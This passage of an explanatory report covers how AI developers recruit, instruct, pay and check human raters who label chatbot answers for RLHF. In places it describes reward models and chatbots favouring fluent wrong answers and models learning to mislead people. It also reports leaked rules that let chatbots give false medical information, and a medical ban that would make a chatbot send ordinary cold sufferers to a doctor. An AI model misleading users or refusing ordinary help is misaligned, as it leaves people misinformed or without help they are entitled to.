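In the first, which he calls extension, raters stand in for the developer and make the choice it would have made if it had time to read every answer. If the developer disagrees with a label, the label is wrong.

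In the second, raters provide evidence about something the developer doesn't know. This can be a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. The developer has a reason to change its mind when raters disagree with it.

In the third role, raters have authority. Their decision counts because of who they are, just as a jury's verdict binds people who would have voted differently. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has this authority. He says it requires a group that is random or representative of the population, and a developer that agrees to accept the group's decisions. An ordinary vendor contract meets neither condition. One objection is that raters can't have independent authority when the developer hires them and designs the process. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies that supervise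 those same governments, and that a developer could likewise step back once the process is running.

Each role needs a different question and a different way of checking the answers. The usual checks are measures of how often raters agree and gold tasks, which have known answers and are mixed unmarked into a rater's other work.

| Role of the rater | Question that suits it | How to check the labels |
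|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold tasks labeled by the developer; agreement between raters |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Agreement between raters |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither: disagreement may be real |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither: there is no outside answer to match |

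Suppose 60 out of 100 raters find a joke about a politician offensive and 40 don't. If the raters are standing in for the developer, one group has misread the policy and needs retraining. If they are providing evidence of public opinion, the 60–40 split is the result, and retraining the minority would destroy it. If they have the authority to decide, a majority vote might settle the matter, though Coyne says this needs a separate moral argument.

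Mixing the roles can cause problems for a developer. Coyne says that asking raters for community standards and then removing those who disagree with the developer is self-defeating. He finds a milder version at Anthropic, which left the definitions to its crowdworkers but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel, so some of the researchers' own judgment influenced the labels. A developer could also publicly claim to defer to experts or the community while quietly overruling them. It would then appear to share responsibility for a harmful answer with its raters, even though it had kept nearly all the control.

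Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. But he points out that a rater told to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whose idea of harm to apply. The instructions support his point because they mix different kinds of judgment. The definitions and the trade-off rule are OpenAI's policy, but raters have to make a factual prediction when they decide which answer is more likely to hurt an end user, and they use their own taste when they apply the customer assistant test. Coyne suggests that such mixtures may partly explain why raters often disagree, but he offers no measurements, and raters also disagree because they are careless or because the answers are equally good.

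He mainly recommends dividing a judgment into parts and choosing a role for each. A developer might have doctors check medical facts, apply its own policy on refusals, and survey a representative group about what is offensive.

### Asking about help and harm separately

Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) tested one such division in *Safe RLHF*, though for a different reason. They thought that weighing helpfulness against harmlessness in a single choice confused crowdworkers. For example, one answer to "How to become a serial killer" might be thorough and well organized, while another refuses and warns of the legal consequences. The first does more of what the user asked and the second is safer, so a rater asked only which is better has to decide how much each quality counts.

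Dai and colleagues split the task into steps. The rater first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The rater then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, ignoring the other quality each time. For comparison, they also collected labels by asking raters one overall question about answers from the same round of the project.

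| Question | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Which answer is better overall? | 61.65% |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 69.00% |
| Which answer is safer? | 66.53% |

The researchers themselves also checked 10% of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the checked labels from the separate questions, but fewer than 80% of those from the overall question.

These results support splitting the question, but they come from one project with one group of crowdworkers, and the paper reports no margin of error for the agreement rates. The separate questions are also easier because raters don't have to decide how much harm a helpful answer can excuse, so splitting the question did not bring them to agree on that. If agreement on one question were unrelated to agreement on the other, two raters would give the same answers to both only about 46% of the time (0.69 × 0.6653).

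The decision passes to the developer, who has to make it during training. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative ones for safe answers. They then trained the language model to maximize

helpfulness − λ × harm

where λ sets how much harm counts. Take a detailed answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, and a refusal that scores 1 and −1. If λ is 0.5, the detailed answer wins by 2 to 1.5. If λ is 1, the refusal wins by 2 to 1. Dai and colleagues didn't fix λ in advance. They set a limit on average harm, and the training program raised λ when the model went over the limit and lowered it when the model was safely under.

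They also tried seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one quality but worsened the other, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate ones worse than the adjustable λ. After three rounds of the full method, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. That drop can't be attributed entirely to the separate questions, because the researchers also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

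With separate labels, a developer can change the balance later without paying for new labels. It can use the same data to set a strict limit for a children's product and a looser one for a novelist's writing tool. A single overall label includes the rater's own balance, which the developer can't remove afterward.

### Guidelines that became public in 2025

Several sets of confidential guidelines became public in the summer of 2025. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page guide to chatbot safety, last updated in July 2024, that the vendor had left in a Google Doc open to anyone with the link. Much of the guide distinguished requests a chatbot should answer from similar ones it should refuse.

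| The chatbot may answer | The chatbot should refuse |
|---|---|
| "How do people break into office buildings?", in general terms | "How do I break into an office building?" |
| How companies manufacture guns, and how different kinds compare | Instructions for making a 3D gun |
| A request for a good joke about gay people, with one that insults nobody | A request for an essay claiming that gay people push an agenda on others |

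Raters can apply rules like these quickly, but the rules are easy to get around. The two questions about office buildings differ by only a couple of words, and someone planning a burglary could ask either one. Most of the protection comes from keeping the permitted answer general. Surge allowed a mention of unsecured entrances but no practical instructions. If raters pay more attention to how a question is worded than to how much detail the answer contains, a reward model could learn to do the same.

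Surge was much stricter about medicine than OpenAI had been. It banned medical advice and told raters that the chatbot should refer the user to a healthcare professional. A model trained under this rule would tend to send a person with a cold to the doctor. OpenAI had treated medicine as an area where accuracy mattered more than usual, which allowed correct answers.

Surge also told its raters that most of the latest changes let chatbots do more. It said that raters who kept marking answers unsafe when they personally thought them fine were probably misreading the rules or overthinking. After a change like this, a new label can contradict an old one even though both raters followed their instructions. A developer who combines old and new labels needs to know which version of the guidelines applied to each label.

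In an AI safety guide, Surge told raters that claims about AI taking over the world were not dangerous content and should be marked "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labor who spoke to Inc., saw this as evidence of a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. The rule may have a narrower meaning, since it classifies what a chatbot writes about AI, and an answer about an AI takeover doesn't help anyone bring one about.

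Surge took the guide offline after Inc. contacted the company. Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research, although it was last updated only a year before Inc.'s article. Neither the article nor Surge's reply identifies a model trained on labels that followed these rules.

Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s* reports on a second document, a Surge spreadsheet of websites that workers on an Anthropic project could and couldn't use. It allowed Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and barred *The New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said that it had never seen the list and that Surge had created it without Anthropic's involvement. If so, Anthropic was paying for labels shaped partly by Surge's preferences, which it didn't know about. A developer can reduce this risk by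 asking for every instruction that raters receive, including lists and chat messages.

Earlier in the summer, Business Insider had reported that Scale AI's client files were exposed. According to Inc., Scale began to restrict access after the report.

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes a Reuters report on a Meta document, leaked in August, that used more than 200 pages to define acceptable chatbot behavior for staff and contractors. The rules had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children and to give false medical information. Long and detailed guidelines can therefore still permit harmful answers. If a company checks its raters against its own labels, a rater who objects to such an answer gets marked down. Outsiders can only spot the problem if they can read the rules. Willison argues that AI laboratories should be more open about them, because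 documents like this are some of the best descriptions of how the systems are supposed to behave.

### From comparisons to rubrics

Comparisons work less well for professional tasks. A rater can often tell which of two financial analyses reads better, but may not notice that one uses the wrong tax rate. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that people in the industry worried that chatbots trained on raters' scores had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Advertising copy and legal advice can't be tested automatically the way computer code can, so AI developers began paying professionals to write tests for them.

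On one project for the vendor Mercor, a few hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a rubric, which is a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and someone else reviewed it. Other contractors grade the rubrics or use them to score a chatbot's answers. Some write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer step by step, in the style of a model's chain of thought, for use in training. Contrary Research reports that Surge's experts write rubrics too.

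Some developers only want rubrics for prompts that their model gets wrong, so the professional first has to find one, which can take a lot of ingenuity. A model may pass an advanced physics exam and still tell a traveler to change between two train lines that never meet. Mercor also puts lawyers, bankers and human resources managers into teams that act out the work of an invented company. One team might write a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts for a fictional mining firm that is considering a move into data centers. A second team then uses these files to create tasks the model fails and writes rubrics for them. Rubrics collected this way concentrate on a model's weak points, which is useful for training, but a score on them will understate how well the model does on ordinary requests.

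Here is a short example, invented for illustration. A bakery owner asks for an email to customers, because almond cookies sold on Saturday had a "nut-free" label. A food safety specialist might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names the product and the day of sale | 3 |
| States that the cookies contain almonds and the label was wrong | 5 |
| Tells anyone with a nut allergy not to eat them | 5 |
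| Explains how to get a refund | 2 |
| Is under 150 words | 1 |
| Plays down the risk to people with allergies | −5 |

The first email is warm and apologetic. It identifies the cookies, admits the mistake, offers a refund and stays short, but leaves out the warning not to eat them. It earns 11 of 16 points, or 69%. The second is blunt and omits the refund, but it includes the warning and meets the other criteria, earning 14 points, or 88%. A rater comparing the two might well prefer the first, because it is nicer to read and the missing warning is easy to overlook.

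The points matter as much as the criteria. If the first five criteria were worth one point each, both emails would score four out of five, and a missing refund would count as much as a missing allergy warning. OpenAI's raters had a written rule for trade-offs like this, but in a rubric, the person who assigns the points makes the trade-off in advance for every answer to that prompt. In Coyne's terms, the specialist's criteria are evidence about food safety, but the points also express a policy. A developer with firm views on that policy should set the points itself or give rubric writers rules for setting them.

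Rubric writers also need guidelines. Judges, whether people or AI models, will disagree about whether an email "sounds professional", but they will usually agree about whether it "names the product in the first sentence". But criteria that are easy to check are also easy to satisfy without helping anyone. For example, an email could earn full marks for including a warning even if the warning is in the last line, after three paragraphs of apology.

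A rubric also gives no credit or penalty for anything its author didn't think of. If the email included an invented phone number for the health department, it would lose no points under the rubric above. A person comparing two emails might notice the number and object, even though no instruction mentioned it. Developers can combine the two methods by asking raters to compare a sample of high-scoring answers and adding a criterion whenever the raters find a fault the rubric missed.

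## Selecting raters and matching them to tasks

Two people can follow the same guidelines and still prefer different responses, so a developer also has to choose its raters. In the early methods they described in 2022, OpenAI tested candidates on the labeling itself, while Anthropic looked at how well they wrote. Vendors have since moved toward people with degrees and professional experience, but there is little evidence that their labels are better.

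### OpenAI's screening test

Some prompts from OpenAI's customers were toxic, sexual, violent or political. OpenAI wanted raters who would notice harmful responses and understand what different groups found offensive, so Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates from Upwork and Scale AI a four-part screening test.

| What the candidate did | How OpenAI judged it |
|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive text in prompts and responses | Agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75% |
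| Ranked several responses to the same prompt | Agreement with the researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75% |
| Wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Average score from the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7 |
| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | Subjectively, to cover a broad range of areas across the team |

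The last question substituted for choosing raters by demographic group, which OpenAI couldn't legally do. Candidates assessed themselves, which favored the overconfident.

Soft cutoffs make sense because a short ranking test measures agreement imprecisely. Suppose a test has 50 comparisons, so a candidate needs 38 matches to reach 75%. A candidate who agrees with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run would still fail about one time in five, and one who agrees only 70% of the time would pass about as often. The 75% bar was also fairly high, since researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarization project had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

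The test favored people who already judged responses as OpenAI's staff did, because the researchers' labels served as the answer key. That suits a developer who wants raters to stand in for it, the role Coyne calls extension, but it is a poor way to learn what the public thinks. The test also didn't clearly make the team more consistent, since raters whom OpenAI later hired without it agreed with one another slightly more often.

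Only 19 of OpenAI's raters, fewer than half the team, answered the survey. Half of those who gave their gender were men and 44% were women. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three-quarters were under 35. Nearly 90% had a degree, including 37% with a master's, but none had a doctorate. The respondents were not a representative sample of the people who would use the model.

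### Anthropic's prolific writers

Anthropic used a lighter process, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better at choosing the more helpful response. Reading a few conversations was easier than checking labels, so they assessed workers on their writing and didn't filter them by how often their choices matched the researchers' own.

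Anthropic began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. Spot checks suggested that the general and international pool produced considerably worse data, though the researchers didn't study this systematically. They let people work before evaluating anyone. Because about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, the researchers assessed only those workers, looking mainly for sophisticated and varied conversations. Those who did well joined a list of select workers who stayed with the project. Anthropic also hired people through Upwork, where paying by the hour made it easier to encourage careful work, but the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied most of the data.

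Checking 20 workers instead of hundreds saves a lot of effort, but it makes the dataset depend on the preferences of very few people. If 20 workers produce 80% of the labels, each supplies 4% on average. In a dataset the size of Anthropic's first, which had about 86,000 comparisons, that is about 3,400 per worker. One prolific worker who strongly prefers bullet points could therefore noticeably affect the reward model.

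The researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. That is well below OpenAI's cutoff, although the tasks were different.

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote well but did not check facts carefully. They often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 (it is 538) than to the better answer, which admitted ignorance and suggested trying Google. The crowdworkers' choices may not fully explain this mistake, because researchers wrote the fluent explanation themselves and the reward model had learned only from model-written responses.

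### The move to specialists

Few people can tell whether a proof has a gap or a contract clause is unenforceable. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that people use language models for harder tasks as the models improve, so useful feedback requires raters who know the subject deeply. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest language models. The hiring shows that these companies expected specialists to be worth the money, but it doesn't show that specialists produced better labels.

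Specialist recruitment now covers many fields. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and was looking for astronomers, psychologists, industrial engineers, investment bankers, poets and comedians.

Applicants to Mercor first have a video interview with an AI system. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes how Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, applied in the summer of 2025. She told the interviewer about a real case, and it asked for more detail about the parent involved, much as her human supervisors would have. Two weeks later she was working on her first tasks. A male voice called Melvin interviewed Katya, a former journalist who spoke to 凤凰网 under a pseudonym, and asked specific questions about her résumé. Her job offer came a few weeks later and required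 a background check and monitoring software on her computer. According to Mint, Mercor also asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens and show their work.

The Turkish news site Bianet claims that AI interviewers also use candidates' pacing and enunciation to judge how logically they think, but it gives no source. A vendor that did this could reject a good rater for having an accent, even though the job is mostly reading and typing.

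### What the credentials show

A degree or work history is evidence that someone has learned a subject. An interview can catch people who have exaggerated their experience, since it is hard to improvise details about a case that never happened. But an interview about social work doesn't test whether a candidate can spot the error in one of two plausible case reports. OpenAI's screening test was closer to the job because candidates had to rank responses.

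Research on medical training gives another reason to doubt an interview about a single case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a long-standing finding that a doctor's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. In a study of 6,342 medical students, about 80% of the variation in errors came from the individual questions. A vendor would therefore learn more about a rater from 30 short comparisons on different topics than from a long conversation about one. Nvidia used a work sample of this kind for its first HelpSteer dataset, admitting only raters who had passed a training course and preliminary assignments.

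Vendors also advertise how selective they are. According to Bianet, Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of candidates, and people with doctorates complain on Reddit that they were rejected for no apparent reason. A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality, because it also falls when more unsuitable people apply. Mercor encourages applications with a $250 referral bonus, which Mint says contributed to a flood of job posts on LinkedIn. If Mercor accepted the 30,000 contractors it had in 2025 at the advertised rate, 1.5 million to 3 million people would have applied.

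Even a well-chosen expert can be assigned to the wrong task. Kozak's work matched her experience, since she helped write prompts about fictional social work cases, such as a request for the developmental history of a pupil who needs a special education plan. Katya's first project, writing sample questions and ideal answers, also drew on her experience as a writer. After it was canceled, Mercor offered her a job rating chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. She had to judge whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. The offer came on a Sunday evening, and training was due to start 45 minutes after she signed. A journalist can judge English prose, but an experienced language teacher would have a better idea of which corrections help a learner.

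An expert may also have a chatbot do the work, in which case the developer pays an expert's rate for the chatbot's opinion. Mercor told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI to write their critiques of AI responses.

### HelpSteer3 and its specialist raters

HelpSteer3-Preference, which Nvidia released in 2025, is one of the few public datasets that describe their specialist raters in any detail. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated, a language services company, supplied them for prompts in other languages.

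Three to five people independently compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models.

| Type of prompt | Extra requirement for raters | Comparisons | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | Degree in a relevant subject | 4,918 | 0.894 |
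| Code | Work experience in software engineering | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Other languages | Fluency in the language | 8,063 | 0.857 |

Weighted kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The specialists in science and code have almost the same scores as the generalists. But Wang and colleagues calculated these scores after cleaning the data. For each comparison, they kept the three most similar labels and discarded the comparison if even those three differed by more than two points. This would have raised agreement in every group and may have hidden differences between the groups.

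Wang and colleagues also trained separate reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In both, the reward model has to pick the better of two responses.

| Labels used for training | RM-Bench overall | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench overall | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 77.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| STEM only | 78.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
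| Code only | 73.5% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |

The model trained on software engineers' labels scored worst of the three on JudgeBench's coding questions. All the reported scores are multiples of 1/42, so this part of the benchmark is small, and the gap between the general and code models is probably two questions. Still, the engineers' labels showed no sign of an advantage there. Wang and colleagues suspect the guidelines, which also told raters to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmarks reward only correct code. An expert following those guidelines will sometimes choose a readable program over a correct one.

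The STEM results are more encouraging. The STEM set had about a quarter as many comparisons as the general set, but the reward model trained on it scored slightly higher on RM-Bench and slightly lower on JudgeBench. The two groups of raters saw different prompts, though, so the subject matter could explain these results as easily as the raters' degrees. Removing the STEM labels from the full dataset lowered the RM-Bench score by 1.4 points and raised the JudgeBench score by the same amount.

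Scale's raters usually called one response clearly better, while Translated's raters more often hedged. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses more alike. The reward model trained on Scale's labels was also much more biased toward long responses. It ranked a short correct response above a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but above a long incorrect one only 59.8% of the time. For the model trained on Translated's labels, the figures were 84.7% and 78.3%. Differences in prompts and languages may account for some of this, but a developer comparing vendors should check raters' labeling habits as well as their degrees.

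### How often doctors agree

Expertise does not settle every question. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes an unusually large set of expert judgments. Doctors read a conversation and a model's response, then decided whether the response met a given criterion, on matters such as emergency referrals or asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases were judged by two doctors, and the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

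Much of the agreement in the other 77.5% could be due to chance. The doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75%, apparently using a different calculation. It also reports that an AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

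Borgohain and Mariathas then examined why these decisions varied. Differences between doctors, such as some being stricter than others, explained 2.4% of the variation. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and how an individual doctor reacted to it. The researchers identified seven doctors with unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer with a similar panel would therefore gain very little from finding and dismissing such raters.

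Matching doctors to cases in their own specialty made no detectable difference either, but the test was weak, and a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The dataset doesn't list the doctors' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the kinds of cases each doctor had graded. On average, only 42% of a doctor's cases fell into the inferred specialty.

Clarifying the prompts looks more promising than replacing the doctors. When a prompt was ambiguous or lacked important context, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for a clear one. Prompts about questions that medicine hasn't settled caused no more disagreement than clear ones. If a user asks whether a painkiller is safe without mentioning their age or other medicines, one doctor may imagine a healthy adult and another a frail patient. Adding those details could reduce disagreement and cost less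 than recruiting better doctors. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

These doctors were checking criteria, and they might agree more or less often if they chose directly between two responses. Other medical judgments show similar limits, however. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached the expected diagnosis for 75.3% of breast biopsies, but only 48% of borderline ones.

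### Facts, taste and price

How much an expert rater helps depends on what makes a response better. Raters can find a dead web link if they have time and are told to check, but most lack the knowledge to spot a wrong drug dose. A program can test code by running it, but an engineer may notice that the code will be hard to maintain.

Expertise is less useful for matters of taste. A poet can tell whether a sonnet follows the traditional form, but may like difficult poems that most readers don't. People who send and receive birthday cards are better judges of a product that writes birthday verses. A developer could ask the poet about form and ordinary readers about enjoyment, separating the two questions as Dai and colleagues did with helpfulness and harm.

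The boundary between factual criteria and value judgments is not always clear. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to sort HealthBench's criteria. The models classed about 70% of them as requiring a value judgment, but often disagreed about which ones. Doctors disagreed with each other slightly more often on those criteria, but whether a criterion required a value judgment explained only about 1% of their disagreement. Doctors can also disagree on a factual criterion when they read the same vague sentence differently.

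For factual questions, the alternative to one expert is often several generalists. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, one expert comparison costs $15 and three generalist comparisons cost $13.50. The table shows how often a majority of three generalists would be right if they made mistakes independently.

| Chance that one generalist is right | Chance that the majority of three is right |
|---|---|
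| 80% | 90% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% |

If each generalist is right 70% of the time, an expert has to be right more than 78% of the time to justify the price. But when a polished wrong answer fools most generalists, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate. Generalists may also share misconceptions, so their errors aren't independent and the vote helps less than the table shows.

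A developer can test this before placing a large order by giving both groups the same 500 comparisons with known answers. At the same prices, this would cost about $9,750 ($7,500 for the experts and $2,250 for the generalists). A test of this size can detect a gap in accuracy of about six percentage points. HelpSteer3 doesn't provide such a comparison because each group of raters had its own prompts.

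### When raters may skip a task

However carefully a vendor matches people to work, a rater will eventually receive a question they can't judge. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to skip a task if it was very unclear, and its contractors marked about 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model as ambiguous. The skip rule helps when a rater can't tell what the user wanted, but not when a rater understands a question about organic chemistry and doesn't know which answer is right. Lambert's instructions covered this case by letting raters skip unfamiliar subjects.

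Forcing raters to answer comparisons they can't judge can make the labels less accurate. Suppose a developer orders 1,000 similar chemistry comparisons, and the raters know enough to judge 300 of them with 85% accuracy. If they skip the rest, the developer gets 300 labels, of which 255 are right. If they have to answer them all and guess at random on the other 700, the developer gets 1,000 labels, of which about 605 are right, so accuracy falls to 60.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this would shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad answers from about 1.7 to 0.4. If the guessing raters instead lean toward the more fluent answer and it is usually wrong, the reward model learns to score fluent wrong answers above correct ones.

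The developer can send skipped tasks to a specialist instead of dropping them, so that the hardest prompts aren't lost. Skip rates also show which specialists to recruit. For example, if raters skip 2% of cooking prompts and 40% of tax prompts, the developer needs accountants.

A rater who can't check the chemistry in a response can often still judge whether it follows the requested format or explains its steps clearly. Those judgments are useful if the developer records them separately. If the form records only which response is better, the developer will train the reward model on a judgment about layout as if it were a judgment about chemistry.

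Raters also need to skip tasks they know they can't judge, which is harder if the vendor doesn't pay for skipped tasks. A confident rater may not realize that they lack the expertise for a task. Gold tasks on specialist subjects can reveal this if "skip" counts as an acceptable answer.

HelpSteer3 gave its raters the option "neither response is valid". The option was for judging the responses, so raters weren't supposed to choose it just because they didn't know the subject. Nvidia removed a comparison from the dataset if even one rater chose this option. That keeps the reward model from learning to prefer one useless answer to another, but it also means that one rater's mistake can remove a good comparison. If five people label each comparison and each picks the option by mistake 2% of the time, the developer loses almost 10% of its good comparisons.

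## Setting time limits and pay

A rater who knows enough chemistry to find an error in a response still needs time to look for it. Vendors usually set the time limit and pay for each task, but developers influence both through their budgets and sometimes shorten the time limit themselves.

### What each pay scheme rewards

Suppose a vendor expects a comparison to take 6 minutes and wants to pay about $30 an hour. It can pay $3 per comparison, or it can pay by the hour, with or without a task timer. The table shows what a rater would earn per hour of actual work, assuming another task is always available.

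| Time the rater takes | $3 per task | $30 an hour, no limit | $30 an hour, pay stops at 6 minutes | $30 an hour, no pay for a task that runs over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $60 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 6 minutes | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 10 minutes | $18 | $30 | $18 | $0 |

Per-task pay rewards speed, since a rater who works twice as fast earns twice as much. Hourly pay removes that reward but lets people work slowly on purpose, so vendors add timers. If pay stops when the timer runs out, a rater who goes over the limit on a difficult comparison earns nothing for the extra time, just as under per-task pay. If the vendor withholds all pay for a task that runs over, a rater who is still unsure near the limit has a strong reason to guess.

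A price per task can also hide low hourly pay. The Nation gives the example of a $50 assignment that might take 6 hours or 16, which is $8.33 or $3.13 an hour. Even a well-meaning employer can underestimate the time if it has never done the task or forgets that people need breaks.

Advertised hourly rates can overstate what contractors earn. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for skilled raters. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. He also did two hours of unpaid onboarding and earned nothing for a problem that the model solved too quickly. If he had spent five hours writing accepted problems, five reviewing, two on onboarding and one on rejected problems, he would have earned $375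 for 13 hours, or about $29 an hour.

Some vendors also measure productivity. Insightful, the monitoring software on some Mercor projects, times work to the second and records what contractors do on their computers. According to 凤凰网, Mercor may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, and a contractor who doesn't type for several minutes gets a message asking whether they are still working. Typing is a poor measure of work in preference labeling, because comparing two long responses is mostly reading.

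Another option is to pay for accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in an experiment on how well people judge model answers, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They paid $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, which was possible because they knew the right answers. A developer usually doesn't, so it would have to base the bonus on gold tasks or on agreement with other raters. Paying for agreement encourages raters to guess what others will choose.

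Hourly rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Julián Posada of Yale University found Outlier advertising up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These are the highest rates on offer, so they are a poor guide to what a typical rater earns.

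### How long a careful comparison takes

A rater who reads 240 words a minute needs 5 minutes to read two 600-word responses, so a 6-minute limit leaves 1 minute to check facts and decide.

| Length of each response | Time to read both | Time left from 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 1 min 40 s | 4 min 20 s |
| 400 words | 3 min 20 s | 2 min 40 s |
| 600 words | 5 min | 1 min |
| 720 words | 6 min | None |

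These figures don't include reading the prompt and guidelines or rereading a confusing paragraph. In one minute, a rater can open a few links, but probably can't both check a drug dose and trace a quotation to its source. Raters can save time by skimming, but then the headings, opening lines and tone affect their judgment more than the details do.

A time limit that works at the start of an order may also become too short later. In Meta's order for Llama 2, the average example was 84% longer in the last batch than in the first. If a vendor kept the same time limit throughout an order like that, its raters would have less time to check each claim as the responses became harder to tell apart.

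More time costs more money. At the hypothetical price used earlier, $4.50 for 6 minutes, each extra minute adds 75 cents to a comparison. A budget of $450,000 buys 100,000 comparisons at 6 minutes each or 60,000 at 10 minutes each. If raters' mistakes are random, the value of the two datasets is roughly proportional to

number of labels × (2p − 1)²

where p is the chance that a label is right. The value falls to zero at 50%, when raters are only guessing. If raters are right 70% of the time with a 6-minute limit, the smaller dataset is better when the extra 4 minutes raise their accuracy above about 76%. This understates the case for more time if hurried raters tend to make the same mistake, such as trusting the more confident answer, because shared mistakes don't cancel out.

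### What raters report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, reports the largest recent survey of these workers in the United States. The advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America that represents workers at Google's parent company, surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 in depth.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. For someone with the median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would lower the effective rate to about $11.76 an hour.

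Many of the respondents' employers gave them an average estimated time for each task. More than half of these workers felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

The survey was voluntary and took about 10 minutes. TechEquity and AWU-CWA said on the form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would inform policy ideas and support efforts to build worker power. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages don't reliably describe all US raters. The survey also covered a wider group than preference labelers, including people who rate search results. Respondents judged for themselves whether they had enough time, and nobody compared their accuracy under shorter and longer limits.

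Accounts published in 2026 describe time limits shrinking partway through a project. A communications specialist who spoke to Bianet as "Victoria" joined a project for a leading AI laboratory through a talent broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total and spent much of her time refreshing the page in case a task appeared.

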